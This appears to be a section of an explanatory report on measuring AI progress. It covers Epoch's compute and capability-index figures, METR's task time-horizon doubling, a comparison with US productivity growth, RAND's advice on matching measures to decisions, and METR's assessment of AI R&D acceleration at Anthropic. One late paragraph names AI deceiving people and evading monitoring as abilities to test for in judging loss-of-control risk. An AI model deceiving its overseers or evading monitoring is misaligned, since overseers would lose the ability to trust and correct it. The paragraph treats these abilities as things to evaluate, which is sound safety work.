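Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Developers rarely publish the training compute of their newest models, so this estimate is less current than the test results below.

Epoch also combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167, so the ranking of the best models depends on which abilities Epoch counts. The index has no natural zero, so it cannot show how many times more capable one model is than another.

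METR's older tasks became too easy to give reliable time horizons above 16 hours, so it added harder ones for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 4.3 months, and every 197 days over the whole series.

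The table compares these rates with the growth of US output per hour, which has averaged about 2% a year over the long run.

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold a year | 5 to 6 months |
| METR task length | About 10-fold a year | 3.6 months |
| US output per hour | About 2% a year | 35 years |

These rates are not directly comparable because METR's tasks cover a few kinds of work, whereas US productivity covers the whole economy, including work that AI barely affects. Large gains in a few industries could therefore make little difference to the total.

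Progress is also slower on work that is hard to check. In the METR update, researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

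### Choosing a measure for a decision

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend matching the evidence to the decision. They would base safety measures on what AI can do and workforce policy on observed changes, such as lost jobs and higher productivity. The choice of measure can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only in 2116.

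The most useful measure for warning time is how much AI speeds up AI research, since that could shorten every later step. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. At the current pace measured by METR, the 50% time horizon would grow from one work week to two in less than four months, though a 50% success rate is a lenient standard for a project.

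Anthropic has set a threshold of this kind for itself. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Meeting this threshold would be a jump in growth rate, like those Hanson describes, and would not require a jump in any one model's capability.

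METR investigated the speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026. METR's central estimate was about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The central estimate supports this view, but the lower end of the range does not. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

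Assessing the risk of losing control of AI requires testing for specific abilities, such as deceiving people or evading monitoring, and recording what AI systems have permission to do. A broad average could miss an AI that is exceptionally persuasive but poor at most jobs. Davidson acknowledges that his model cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. The number of running copies also matters, because a million copies may be dangerous even if a single supervised copy with the same ability is harmless.

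Economic planners need to know what organizations produce with AI, which can differ greatly from how much work AI does. Suppose AI lets programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, but writing code is only 36% of the work behind a software release. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by only 30%. A planner who counted lines of code would therefore expect a much larger economic effect than one who counted releases.
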